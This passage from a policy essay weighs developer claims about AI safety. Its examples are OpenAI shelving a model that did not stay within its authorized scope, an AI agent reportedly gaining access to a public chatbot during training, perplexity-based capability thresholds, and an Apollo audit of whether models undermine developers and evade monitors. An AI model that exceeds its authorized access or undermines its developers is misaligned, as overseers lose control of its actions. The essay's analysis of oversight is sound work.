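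Later that month OpenAI acted clearly against its commercial interest by shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It also paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

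These decisions are stronger evidence than the research-intern claim, because a company that earns money from new models has little reason to invent a fault in one. Wolitzky's point about experts who report against their own bias applies here. OpenAI had other motives too. TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom. Another accident soon after a release might have harmed OpenAI more than the delay did. Even if OpenAI paused for that reason, the decision would still count in favour of insiders, because they knew about the fault and acted on it before anyone outside could have.

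Governments could likewise believe a consortium that reported a dangerous fault in its own models. They should be more sceptical if it reported one in another developer's models, since that finding would prolong its monopoly.

### Measures that outsiders cannot yet check

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman cite the September pause and its "real competitive cost" as a reason for shared standards. As InfoCom points out, the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

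OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over N pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in four would lower the perplexity to 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to improve by training for a particular test, which makes it more attractive than most measures of capability.

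However, perplexity depends on the text and on how a laboratory divides it. Suppose a model gives two successive pieces a probability of 1/4 each, for a perplexity of 4. If another laboratory counted them as one piece, an equally good model would give that piece a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold.

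OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time. InfoCom reports that the values come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable. The concern is sensible, but OpenAI proposed this focus after seeing its own results, and Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting the standards will inevitably require judgement. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to run the same published code on a secret text chosen by someone else.

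OpenAI also signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The agreements let them see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the people who did the work. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

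In the most detailed part, an Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will then publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.

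OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

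These terms give outsiders much better evidence than the AGI panel was known to have. They would also keep a consortium from using its secrecy rules to hide an inconvenient result unnoticed. Governments would not learn the secret, but they would know that the consortium had withheld something and which conclusion it affected. However, OpenAI chose the pilot's assessors and no one can force it to invite them back, and the experiments on auditors suggest that both limits would matter. Apollo can also examine existing models, whereas developers shut out by a ban would have nothing comparable to show an assessor.
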